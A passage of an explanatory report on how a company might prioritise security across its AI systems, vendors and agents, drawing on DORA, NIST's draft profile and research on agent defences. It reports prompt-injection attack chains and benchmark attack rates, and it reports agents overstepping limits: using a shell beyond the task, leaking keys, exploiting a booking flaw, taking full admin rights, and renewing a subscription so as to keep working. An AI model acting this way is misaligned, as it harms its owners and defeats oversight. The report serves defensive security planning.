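Ranking suppliers by how many systems use them puts X first. But C can run commands and change code, so a breach at Y might cost more than a breach at X that affected all three systems using it. The count is a reasonable first guess only until the company has loss estimates.

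The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of this kind. It covers digital services in general, not only AI. Article 28 requires firms to record their contracts with technology suppliers and identify those that support critical or important functions. Before a firm signs a contract for one of those functions, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends heavily on that supplier or on closely connected ones.

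European supervisors also rank suppliers for the whole financial sector. Under Article 31, they consider how a large failure at a supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could switch. Supervisors can request documents from a supplier they designate as critical, inspect it and issue recommendations. A single customer might never get that access. But a small AI vendor can be vital to one bank without mattering much to the sector, so the bank still needs its own ranking.

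An approved-model list applies the vendor ranking before anyone builds a system. Security staff examine a few models, and product teams choose from those. Each entry should specify the model, version and host, because a different host means different staff, credentials and software. The list can also set conditions for the connection. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, which links the Drift theft to a later attack through another supplier, requires apps to support logs, alerts and limits on which addresses and programs can connect.

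A company can enforce its list with a gateway, a program that handles every request to a model and blocks unapproved ones. A gateway gives the company one place to keep logs and limit spending, but it also becomes another part that many systems share. The attackers put their malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway component. A short list lets staff examine each vendor more closely, but it also makes more systems depend on each one.

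### Spreading systems across vendors

In the worked example, every supplier had the same 2% risk. Suppose instead that X is a large vendor with a strong security team, and that three smaller vendors would each have a 4% risk. Moving A, B and D to separate small vendors would double the expected loss to $120,000 but lower the chance of losing all three from 2% to about 0.006%. A company that could absorb a $3 million loss would do better to stay with X and protect the connection, but one that would go bankrupt might reasonably pay for the separation.

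Probably nobody at the company knows the real percentages. A large vendor can afford more security staff but is also a more attractive target, and customers can rarely inspect its security. Zscaler was another Drift customer, and its security chief, Sam Curry, said in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

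Most customers cannot buy a control that halves a supplier's own risk, which weakens the argument for such a control. They can restrict addresses, as Okta did, to make it harder for a breach at the supplier to reach them. The work this takes depends on how they have connected their systems. If systems A, B and D share one connection to supplier X, a single address restriction covers all three. If each has its own connection, someone has to configure and test all three. An address restriction does not protect data that X already stores, so the company would need to send X less data or negotiate earlier deletion.

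Replacing X would be slow and expensive because the company would have to rewrite prompts, retest three systems and negotiate new contracts. Work by Kim and colleagues also suggests that the replacement could repeat many of X's errors. If the new vendors were no more secure, the expected loss would still be $60,000. Preparing to disconnect X in an emergency would cost much less. Staff would need a list of tokens to revoke and a way to handle refunds by hand while B was offline.

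Even a company that has left a vendor needs that list. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to security, but planned to keep the old token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The attackers used the token in the meantime.

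## The case for starting with agents that can act on outside systems

The old Drift token was dangerous because of what it gave access to. People who would start with agents argue from cases like this that what a system can reach and change determines the most damage it can do, whatever its purpose and whoever made it. They would list every agent's tools and permissions and begin with the most dangerous combination.

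In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI offers three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is everything an agent can read, change or send to. The effective blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with its controls working. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

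System B shows why the last measure is useful. Suppose B may refund up to $50 at a time, with no limit on the number of refunds. An attacker who sends 1,000 convincing emails could take $50,000 before a person looked at anything. A daily limit of $2,000 would cap the loss at forty full refunds a day. The company can work out both figures from B's settings without guessing how many attackers will try, which is the approach's main practical advantage.

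Permissions do not capture all of an agent's risk, though. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract nobody asked for.

### What six security agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies make an official case for this view in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". The claim concerns how much harm an agent could do, and the agencies give no figures on how often agents do any. They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

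| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker impersonates it | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | Software checks a permission at start-up and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
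| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and the next accepts it |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an outcome | Several agents approve a payment and their separate logs do not show which one erred |

Excess privilege makes several of the other risks worse. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but the agent can delete the logs only because the organisation gave it write access to the whole file system.

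Their procurement scenario follows the same problem through a longer chain:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and trust what it does.
4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and so gains the agent's permissions.
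5. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert sounds, because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

A team that ranked each tool by its own importance would have put the compromised tool near the bottom, but that tool became dangerous when someone connected it to an agent that could make payments.

The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend adding access and autonomy in stages, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An appendix lists ordinary security measures to have in place before taking these steps.

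### Two quick tests

A company with dozens of agents needs a faster way to find the riskiest ones. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers one. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls OWASP's three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send that data out.

The ways data can get out are easy to overlook. Stolen data can leave through any tool that makes a web request, an image that the software loads from an attacker's address, or a link that a user clicks. One tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read problem reports posted by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the routes data could leave by, but a company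 that combines tools from different sources has to do this itself.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who talks B into a refund takes money, and no data has to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by widening the last condition. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

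- it processes untrusted input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work alone, and that it needs either a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context.

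Meta shows how to remove each property from an email assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, or work without access to private data. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can sometimes also change its properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

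### The five systems under the Rule of Two

| System | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside messages | What would remove a property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (applicants) | Yes, CVs | Yes, personal data | No, if a person acts on the ranking | No change needed; stripping out personal details would remove sensitive access |
| B (support) | Yes, customer email | Yes, correspondence and the refund account | Yes, refunds | A person approves each refund before B can issue it |
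| C (coding) | Yes, if it reads outside code or web pages | Yes, private code and keys | Yes, commands and code changes | Let it read only material by known authors |
| D (documents) | Yes, if outsiders wrote any of them | Yes, company documents | Only if the chat window loads outside images or links | Block those images and links |
| E (news) | Yes, web pages | No | No | No change needed; accepting only trusted publishers would remove untrusted input |

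The suggestion for C follows Meta's example of an internal coding agent, which filters what it reads by author and lets a person correct the filter's mistakes. Limiting B's input to trusted senders would stop it from doing its job, because it has to read messages from customers, who are strangers.

B and C have all three properties, so they come first. The rule doesn't rank one above the other, but C has the wider reach because it can run commands and change code that others depend on, while a daily limit can contain B's refunds. D comes third because whether it has two properties or three may depend on a single setting in its chat window. A, which was first in the ranking by use, falls to fourth, and E stays last.

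A system that passes the test can still be unsafe. Suppose E starts publishing its summaries directly on the company's website. It now reads untrusted pages and changes something, but it still passes because it has no sensitive access. A sentence planted in one of those pages could put a false statement on the site under the company's name. Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) as the best practical advice available, but later objected that Meta's diagram marked this pair of properties as "safe". Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege, the principle of giving each system only the access it needs, and that it is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes.

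Testing agents one at a time can also miss the connections between them. If staff save E's summaries in a folder that D searches, text from a hostile news page can reach D. The company would have to test the two systems together and record in its inventory that D can read E's summaries.

### Matching controls to capabilities

The Rule of Two treats a $5 refund and a change to live software alike, because both change something. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a finer-grained method, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

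The framework lists thirteen capabilities, which are kinds of action an agent can take by itself, such as running code, searching the internet, managing files and making business transactions. It uses capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do several. If B's developers replace one payment service with another, the capability stays the same and so do most of the risks.

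Each capability leads to entries in a risk register, the organisation's standing list of what can go wrong. An entry names the source of the risk, the failure and the resulting harm. Besides a capability, the source can be a component, such as the model, or the design of the whole system. The failure may be the agent's own error, manipulation from outside or a faulty tool. B can make business transactions, so its list would include unauthorised payments and leaked payment credentials.

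The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps those that reach its chosen thresholds on both. Each risk comes with recommended controls at three levels:

- Level 0, or cardinal, controls are compulsory.
- Level 1, or standard, controls are ones that teams should adopt or adapt in a meaningful way.
- Level 2, or best-practice, controls are recommendations for high-risk systems.

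A team with little money can therefore see which controls it may postpone. It still has to judge the residual risk afterwards because, according to the paper, plenty will probably remain.

Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first researches a topic on the web. They identify 38 possible risks for it, of which 10 pass the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. Prompt injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The second agent builds and runs simple web apps. They identify 48 risks for it and keep 25.

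The number is larger partly because of what the second agent can do, but also because its owner chose a lower likelihood threshold of 3. An organisation could shorten its list by raising a threshold, without making any agent safer. To compare B with C, a company would have to use the same thresholds for both.

The scores also depend on how an agent is used, because Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to judge impact by the agent's domain, its use case, the sensitivity of its data and how critical the system is. Purpose therefore helps determine which of the risks identified from an agent's capabilities matter. Considering purpose makes the framework more complete, but it also means the framework no longer ranks agents by reach alone. Khoo and colleagues have so far reported no test of whether organisations that use the framework have fewer failures.

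### Tracking risk during a task

An agent's permissions are fixed before it starts work, but harm can build up from steps that each look acceptable. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. A hidden instruction in a log makes the agent restart it repeatedly, so the service never stays up even though each restart is permitted.

Researchers at Purdue University and the AI company Perplexity developed RATION, which measures an agent's risk by keeping running totals of three quantities: tool calls, calls that change data or involve a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. For each type of task, it sets a threshold for each quantity at the level that 95% of past runs without attacks did not exceed.

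It also extracts firm limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails, and it lists the tools that similar tasks have needed. Before each tool call, the software applies these rules:

1. If the call breaks a firm limit or uses a tool that is not on the list, block it and tell the agent why.
2. If the amount used so far plus this call would exceed a threshold, hold the call and ask the agent to reconsider. Then raise that threshold to 1.5 times its old value.
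3. Otherwise, allow the call and update the counts.

Suppose 95% of B's past refund tasks involved no more than four calls that changed something. The fifth such call would trigger a pause, and the threshold would rise to six, then nine. An agent that an attacker had thoroughly hijacked could continue past the pauses, because only the firm limits and the tool list stop a call.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks. DTap covers 14 kinds of work, with attacks written by an automated attacker. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. AgentDojo and ASB are older and more established. Each pair of figures in the table compares an unprotected agent with one that uses RATION.

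| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The agents ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap and the much older GPT-4.1 for the other three, so the success rates would differ for current models. On AgentDyn, the drop in tasks completed when there were no attacks is well within the margin of error. About one attack in six still succeeded on DTap, the hardest of the four.

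The researchers also switched on the parts of RATION one after another, which shows how much protection each adds. On AgentDyn, the firm limits alone cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool list cut it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds cut it to 1.4%. On the telecom tasks in DTap, the limits and the list together cut the rate from 42.3% to 6.4%, and the thresholds made no further difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from fairly conventional restrictions, and the software could extract fewer of these from a vague request.

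Attacks designed specifically against RATION succeeded more often, up to 15.7% of the time on the telecom tasks. Most of these altered the descriptions of what an agent's tools do, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored trusted copies of the descriptions before each run, the success rate of the two most successful kinds of attack fell to 1.2%. A customer would have to check separately that those copies are trustworthy, because a compromised supplier might be able to change the descriptions.

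### Possible damage and likely damage

Ranking agents by reach ignores probability, just as ranking uses by harm does. Suppose C has a 0.1% chance each year of causing its worst-case loss of $5 million, and B has a 40% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. C's worst case is 100 times as large, but its expected annual loss is $5,000, compared with $20,000 for B. A company that secured C first would be addressing the smaller expected loss.

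Defenders of this approach can reply that nobody at the company knows those percentages. If C's chance were 0.5%, its expected loss would be $25,000 and the order would reverse. The company has no data to tell 0.1% from 0.5%, but it can check what C is permitted to do. The Rule of Two also partly accounts for likelihood, because an agent that reads strangers' text gives attackers an easy way in. As with a shared vendor, a loss the company could not survive may justify putting C first even if its expected loss is lower.

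A small experiment suggests that giving agents permissions they don't need leads to unsafe behaviour. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.1 with five tools in four situations, running each situation ten times before and ten times after adding a simple control. In one, the agent needed only to read and write files, but in four of the ten runs it went beyond the task by using a shell. Removing the shell stopped this, but the agent completed one fewer task out of ten. In another, the agent exposed secret keys in all ten runs because they were in its working environment. Removing the keys stopped the leaks, and the agent still finished every task.

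Filtering the content the agent read worked less well. Hidden instructions in a file succeeded in nine out of ten runs without a filter and five out of ten with one. This supports cutting access before trying to filter inputs. But Goel designed the situations to bring out these risks, so the rates do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

An agent can also exceed the permissions its owner thinks it has. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), the agent in the Australian gym case was OpenClaw, a program running Anthropic's Claude, and it got its early bookings by exploiting a flaw in the gym's software. An inventory would have recorded an assistant that could book gym classes, without mentioning that it could book months ahead or remove a stranger from a waiting list.

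The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to what it calls specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It also warned companies with online services that other people's agents may find and exploit flaws quickly and on a large scale. Du and colleagues saw unprotected agents overstep in a similar way without any attacker. When a web page they needed was missing, the agents did something unsafe, such as trying addresses nobody had asked for, in 83.3% of runs, compared with none when RATION protected them.

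In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes an internal near miss. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. The ceiling for an agent like C therefore includes any permission it could grant itself and any flaw it could exploit in a system within reach. That makes the ceiling harder to calculate than B's daily refund limit but strengthens the case for starting with C.

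### Approvals that people stop reading

Many of these schemes rely on a person to review dangerous actions, but people often approve actions they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, its coding agent, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

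Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose by clicking "approve" than real developers, who may be more careful. Real developers approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. If B asked a person to approve 400 refunds a day, the last hundred would probably get very little attention, and B would in effect regain the property that approval was supposed to remove.

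The obvious remedy is to request approval less often and for larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A fixed program could compare B's ordinary refunds with the order records and send only the unusual ones to a person. If those were 5% of refunds, a reviewer would see 20 a day. The six agencies likewise advise saving approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are.

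Automatic checks have limits too. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A sandbox confines an agent to an isolated environment and does not depend on anyone's attention. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

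### The cost of allowing only low-risk tasks

An organisation that followed the six agencies' advice literally would keep agents away from much of the work it wants them for. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue in *The Integrator Advantage* that the near-term value in small and medium-sized companies lies in simple and medium-complexity work, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order and a delivery receipt. That task requires access to financial records. The paper offers an argument and a framework but no new field data.

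Strict defences can greatly reduce how much of its work an agent completes. Du and colleagues compared RATION with Tool Filter, which restricts the tools available to an agent. On DTap, Tool Filter cut successful attacks to 11.2%, lower than RATION did, but under attack the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks, compared with 65.7% when it had no protection. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

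The agencies can answer that they mean the limit to be temporary. They advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices and standards mature. They also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to use agents for them. Koch and Wellbrock would keep early agents away from hiring decisions, legal commitments and large payments made without human approval. The two sides disagree mainly about tasks that are neither low-risk nor as consequential as these.

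For that work, Koch and Wellbrock suggest three kinds of agent. A "read-first" agent can search and draft but cannot change records. A "prepare-and-approve" agent sets up an action for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles narrowly defined cases by itself and passes everything else on.

B could go through all three stages, first drafting replies and then preparing refunds for staff to approve. Later it might pay refunds under $50 by itself when the carrier's records confirm that a parcel was late, up to the limit of $2,000 a day. B has only two of Meta's three properties in the first two stages, because a person controls every payment, but it has all three properties in the last stage. On this view, B should move up the security queue as the company gives it more freedom, even though its use case and vendor stay the same.

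## The case for basic controls everywhere before any ranking

All the approaches so far begin by deciding which uses, vendors or agents matter most. The alternative is to give every system the same basic controls, known as a baseline, before ranking anything. One argument for this is that most losses come through ordinary weaknesses, such as excess access and badly protected credentials, which a company can fix without knowing which system is worst. Another is that organisations differ too much for any published ranking to suit them all. A third is that a team that ranks early may rank only the threats it has already thought of. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

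### Ordinary weaknesses

Several of the failures described earlier had little to do with AI. The thieves in the Drift case used stolen tokens, the attackers who poisoned LiteLLM took long-lived publishing credentials, and the invented company's assistant D revealed salaries because a filter did not check permissions. Shorter-lived keys, restricted connections and a working permission check would have made these failures less likely or less harmful.

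NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a slide deck for a public meeting, describes the controls for AI systems as largely similar to those for other software. NIST is adapting its standard catalogue of controls to particular kinds of AI, including predictive AI, generative AI and agents. In May 2026 it expected to release the draft for predictive AI that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The method for these adaptations assumes that an organisation already runs a security programme, has installed its chosen controls and checks whether they work, so a company that has done none of this would not meet the guidance's starting conditions.

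Some AI risks need more than standard controls. Commenters on NIST's work gave prompt attacks, theft of model weights and tampering with training data as examples. Better protection for B's credentials, for instance, would not stop a prompt injection from triggering a refund, because B itself would be using those credentials. A cap on refunds would limit the loss, but someone has to examine B specifically to know it needs one.

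A few well-known cases show that ordinary weaknesses can cause serious AI losses, which is enough to justify fixing the ones that are cheapest to fix straight away. These cases cannot establish that ordinary weaknesses cause most AI losses.

### What a baseline could contain

The six security agencies that advise on agents put ordinary security measures in an appendix, as prerequisites for their more specific advice. NIST's commenters suggested agreeing on minimum standards for logging, configuration records, agents' privileges and tests of recovery. For the invented company, a short baseline might look like this:

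| Measure | What the company would do | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, traceable credentials for each AI system | Stop B and C from using shared or personal keys | Misuse of stolen keys, and confusion about which system acted |
| Only the access a job needs | Make D's filter check each user's permissions | Leaks, and the damage a hijacked system can do |
| Fixed package versions, with a delay before new ones | Set this on every machine that builds or runs B and C | Malicious updates |
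| Logs of each system's actions | Record B's refunds and C's commands in one place | The time an intruder has before anyone notices |
| A backup plan | Prepare staff to handle refunds by hand | Disruption from any cause |

Some basic controls take little effort, as Goel found when removing secret keys from an agent that didn't need them. But banning shell access throughout the company would stop C from doing its job, which requires a shell. A sensible baseline can limit every system to the access its job requires, but somebody still has to work out what that is for each system.

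A company can also have a good control that does not cover its AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April meeting, illustrates how easily this can happen. The agency's draft guidance had used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever it found nothing specific to AI, which commenters found ambiguous. NIST prefers to replace the phrase with a statement that it found no AI-specific considerations, which would mean that the existing security programme is sufficient. It also proposed for discussion a definition under which organisations should ensure that their safeguards cover the AI components, their connections, and their outputs and actions.

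That second definition would be more useful to the invented company. Its file server may restrict who can open the salary file while D's search does not apply the restriction. A manager who read that the existing programme was sufficient might never check whether D's search applies it.

### The priorities in NIST's draft

The argument that organisations differ too much for a single ranking has had its fullest test at NIST. The agency's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 security outcomes, such as knowing which laws apply or managing credentials. A "profile" adapts the list to a particular industry or technology. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary profile for AI, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. It considers each outcome in three "focus areas":

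- Secure covers the protection of an organisation's own AI systems.
- Defend covers the use of AI in cyber defence.
- Thwart covers protection against attackers who use AI.

The draft proposed a priority for each outcome in each of three areas. Priority 1 outcomes were among the most critical, and organisations should typically address them immediately, as far as resources allowed. Priority 2 outcomes came next, followed by priority 3 outcomes, which were "foundational", meaning generally important but perhaps less urgent. With 106 outcomes, the full scheme allows up to 318 ratings.

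| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's mission informs its management of cyber risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It understands and manages its legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It knows which of its services outsiders depend on | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| It knows which services it depends on itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It agrees on its objectives for managing risk | 3 | 2 | 3 |
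| It states how much risk it will tolerate | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It manages the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ratings can differ sharply within a row. Legal duties get a 1 under Defend but a 3 in the other two areas. Under Defend, the draft says that AI could help with compliance and that defensive AI tools may handle private data. Risk tolerance gets its highest rating under Thwart, because new kinds of AI-enabled attack may require a company to reconsider what it can accept. A company therefore has to say which of these problems it is trying to solve before it can decide what to do first. The invented company mostly needs the Secure column, and even there several outcomes tie at 1.

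The last row also supports the argument about ordinary weaknesses. Managing credentials gets a 1 under Thwart even though, according to the entry, standard practices apply. The reason given is that AI makes it easier for attackers to gain access to credentials. So AI can make an ordinary control more urgent even if the control itself doesn't change.

Megas and colleagues called their choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field and expert judgement, and they told organisations to raise or lower the ratings to suit their own circumstances.

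### NIST's four options

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and gathered further feedback at a workshop in January 2026. On the priorities, NIST sorted the feedback into requests for different terms, an extra level, better definitions, an explanation of why the same outcome could have three ratings, and a clearer method. In April it offered four ways forward, and its slides applied each of them to the outcome on credentials:

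| Option | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep three levels and define them better | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Add a fourth level for work that should come first | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rate how far AI changes ordinary security practice | Minimal | Significant | Substantial |
| Drop the ratings (NIST's preference) | None | None | None |

The fourth level is almost a baseline within the ranking, because NIST compared it to a set of prerequisites. The numbering in the example is confusing, though, because most readers would take a 4 to be less urgent than a 1, and here it seems to mark what to do first.

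Rating how much AI changes ordinary practice would show a security team where its existing knowledge might fail, but a large change is not necessarily an important one. The example is also confusing. It rates the change under Thwart as "substantial" although the text beside it says that standard practices apply, and the change under Secure as "minimal" although the advice beside it is specific to AI. These ratings may have been placeholders, but they suggest that such a scale would be hard to apply consistently to all 106 outcomes.

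NIST dropped the ratings mainly because the profile has to serve organisations in many sectors, with different regulations and levels of experience. A hospital and a shop may use AI for different work. Many organisations also combine several profiles, and if an outcome is rated 1 in one profile and 3 in another, they have to resolve the conflict themselves. NIST points out that priorities are optional in a profile and that its profiles for satellite networks and for navigation and timing services omit them.

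The agency also worries that ratings will become outdated. Something that needs urgent attention in AI today may soon be routine, but a published list would still present it as a priority.

Security managers also use documents like this to ask for money. If a manager wants to fix something that is vital to her company but rated 3 in the profile, the finance department can point to the 3 and refuse. The word "foundational" makes this worse because it sounds like something to do first but labels the lowest rating. The draft warned that foundational did not mean low priority, but the warning is easy to lose when somebody copies the numbers into a spreadsheet.

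The Defend column also had a technical problem because it mixes the opportunity to use AI for defence with the precautions this requires. For example, agreeing on risk objectives has a 2 in that column. The draft describes an opportunity to use AI for early warnings but lists no special precautions, so the 2 seems to reflect how useful AI could be, though a reader could easily take it for a measure of danger.

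### The case for keeping priorities

In NIST's summary of the feedback, people asked for clearer ratings, and none of the themes was a request to abolish them. NIST itself concluded that no clear version is possible for such a wide audience. It may be right, but that is a surprising response to requests for better definitions.

A small company would probably lose the most. A bank can pay specialists to go through 106 outcomes and choose its own order, while a firm with one security employee may start at the top of the list. NIST acknowledges that priorities can help organisations with limited resources decide what to do first. It expects the profile's explanations and references to guide them instead, but a lone security employee has little time to read them all.

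Some of the arguments for dropping the ratings also support keeping them. A finance department can use a 3 to justify refusing a request, but a manager can also use a 1 to get a request approved. If conflicting ratings push organisations towards different priorities, having no ratings could do the same, since each organisation would have to set its priorities from scratch. Another *Discussion Essay* from NIST (2026), for a meeting in May, proposes publishing the profile as a spreadsheet as well as a PDF, partly because a spreadsheet can have new versions. The agency could use new versions to update outdated ratings.

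As a compromise, NIST could publish example rankings for a few typical organisations, such as a small firm that only uses hosted chat assistants or a bank that builds its own agents. This would help the small firm without implying that a hospital should copy its ranking. It would also mean more work for NIST, and many organisations would not closely match any of the examples.

The dispute is about published rankings, so it only partly supports the case for a baseline. Even if nobody can write one ranking that suits every organisation, the invented company can still rank its own five systems. A published baseline also has a milder version of the same problem. "Keep logs" suits more organisations than "keep logs before you fix permissions", but a hospital and a shop would still need to log different things.

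### What happened after April

NIST had not settled the matter by the May meeting. Its sample spreadsheets still had a column for priorities, and one showed how users could sort by it. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes of the January workshop. This fits the worry that ratings will become outdated.

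NIST has since renamed the project to match its new term for AI, "super intelligence". In mid-November 2026 the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST appears to have published neither a new draft nor a final decision on the priorities.

On 2 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a revised profile for semiconductor manufacturing. Among other changes made after public feedback, it removed the "criticality tables", although NIST had argued in April that priorities can work well in profiles for a single sector. This may hint at where NIST is heading with its AI ratings, but the tables may not have worked in the same way, and the decision doesn't bind the team working on AI.

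### Searching before ranking

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, objects to an earlier step, the decision to focus on high-priority threats. Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system before deciding how to protect it. In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he describes a meeting on AI security at the US National Academies where people kept saying "we need to focus on high priority threats". He accepts that companies are deploying AI fast and that defenders have to move quickly, but he finds the slogan worrying and possibly dangerous.

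He worries that people will rank the threats that come to mind first. They may stop looking once they have found a few that seem serious, or enough to use up the budget for repairs. They may also rank without saying so, misjudge how likely or harmful something is, and never return to the threats they passed over.

Shostack recommends treating "what can go wrong?" and "what are we going to do about it?" as separate questions, and setting priorities only when answering the second. A team can look for threats more systematically by diagramming how data moves through a system and checking the diagram against a list of threat types. One well-known list, STRIDE, covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have).

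Suppose the team responsible for B holds a quick meeting, agrees that prompt injection is serious, and spends the rest of the time discussing refund limits. If they had worked through STRIDE, they would also have asked whether an attacker could flood B with emails so that real customers got no reply. Under repudiation, they might have noticed that B's log shows a fraudulent refund as an ordinary one, so staff couldn't work out later who caused it. Either problem might be minor, but the team needed to identify both before it could rank them.

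A general list has limits too. Shostack suspects that STRIDE may be no better than brainstorming at finding threats unique to language models, and expects a method designed for such models to find more specific ones. Priorities also depend on whose losses count. Much academic work on language models concerns model theft, which matters to the companies that build them. Shostack suggests that this may be less important than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting.

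It is hard to tell afterwards whether a ranking was right. If the company ranks refund fraud first, caps refunds and then sees no fraud, the cap may have worked or the threat may never have been serious. Shostack therefore proposes research on whether rankings are at least consistent, including whether one person gives the same answer at different times. He would like a National Academies panel to consider:

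- what methods exist for finding threats, and what their properties are;
- how quick, cheap methods compare with more structured ones, and what the extra effort buys;
- whether more specific threats lead to more specific defences, or whether there are so few defences that the detail adds little;
- which ways of setting priorities people use, how consistent they are, and what biases they might contain;
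- how to measure the reliability of a method for setting priorities.

Consistency would be a useful minimum, but two analysts can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from the same list.

Shostack argues for searching for threats before ranking, which isn't quite the same as installing basic controls before ranking. The two are connected because some controls work against threats nobody has listed. If B can read only the correspondence it needs, an attacker who hijacks it by some unforeseen method still can't read the rest. The number of different defences needed also matters. If fifty different threats all lead to narrower permissions and better logs, the company can start on those while the search continues, but if each threat needs its own defence, the company needs the results of the search much sooner.

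### Who gets the baseline first

A baseline for every system still has to start somewhere. Suppose one engineer at the invented company has to give each system its own credentials. C takes longest because 300 developers use it. The figures are invented:

| System | Days of work | Expected loss for each day of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A (applicants) | 1 | $10 |
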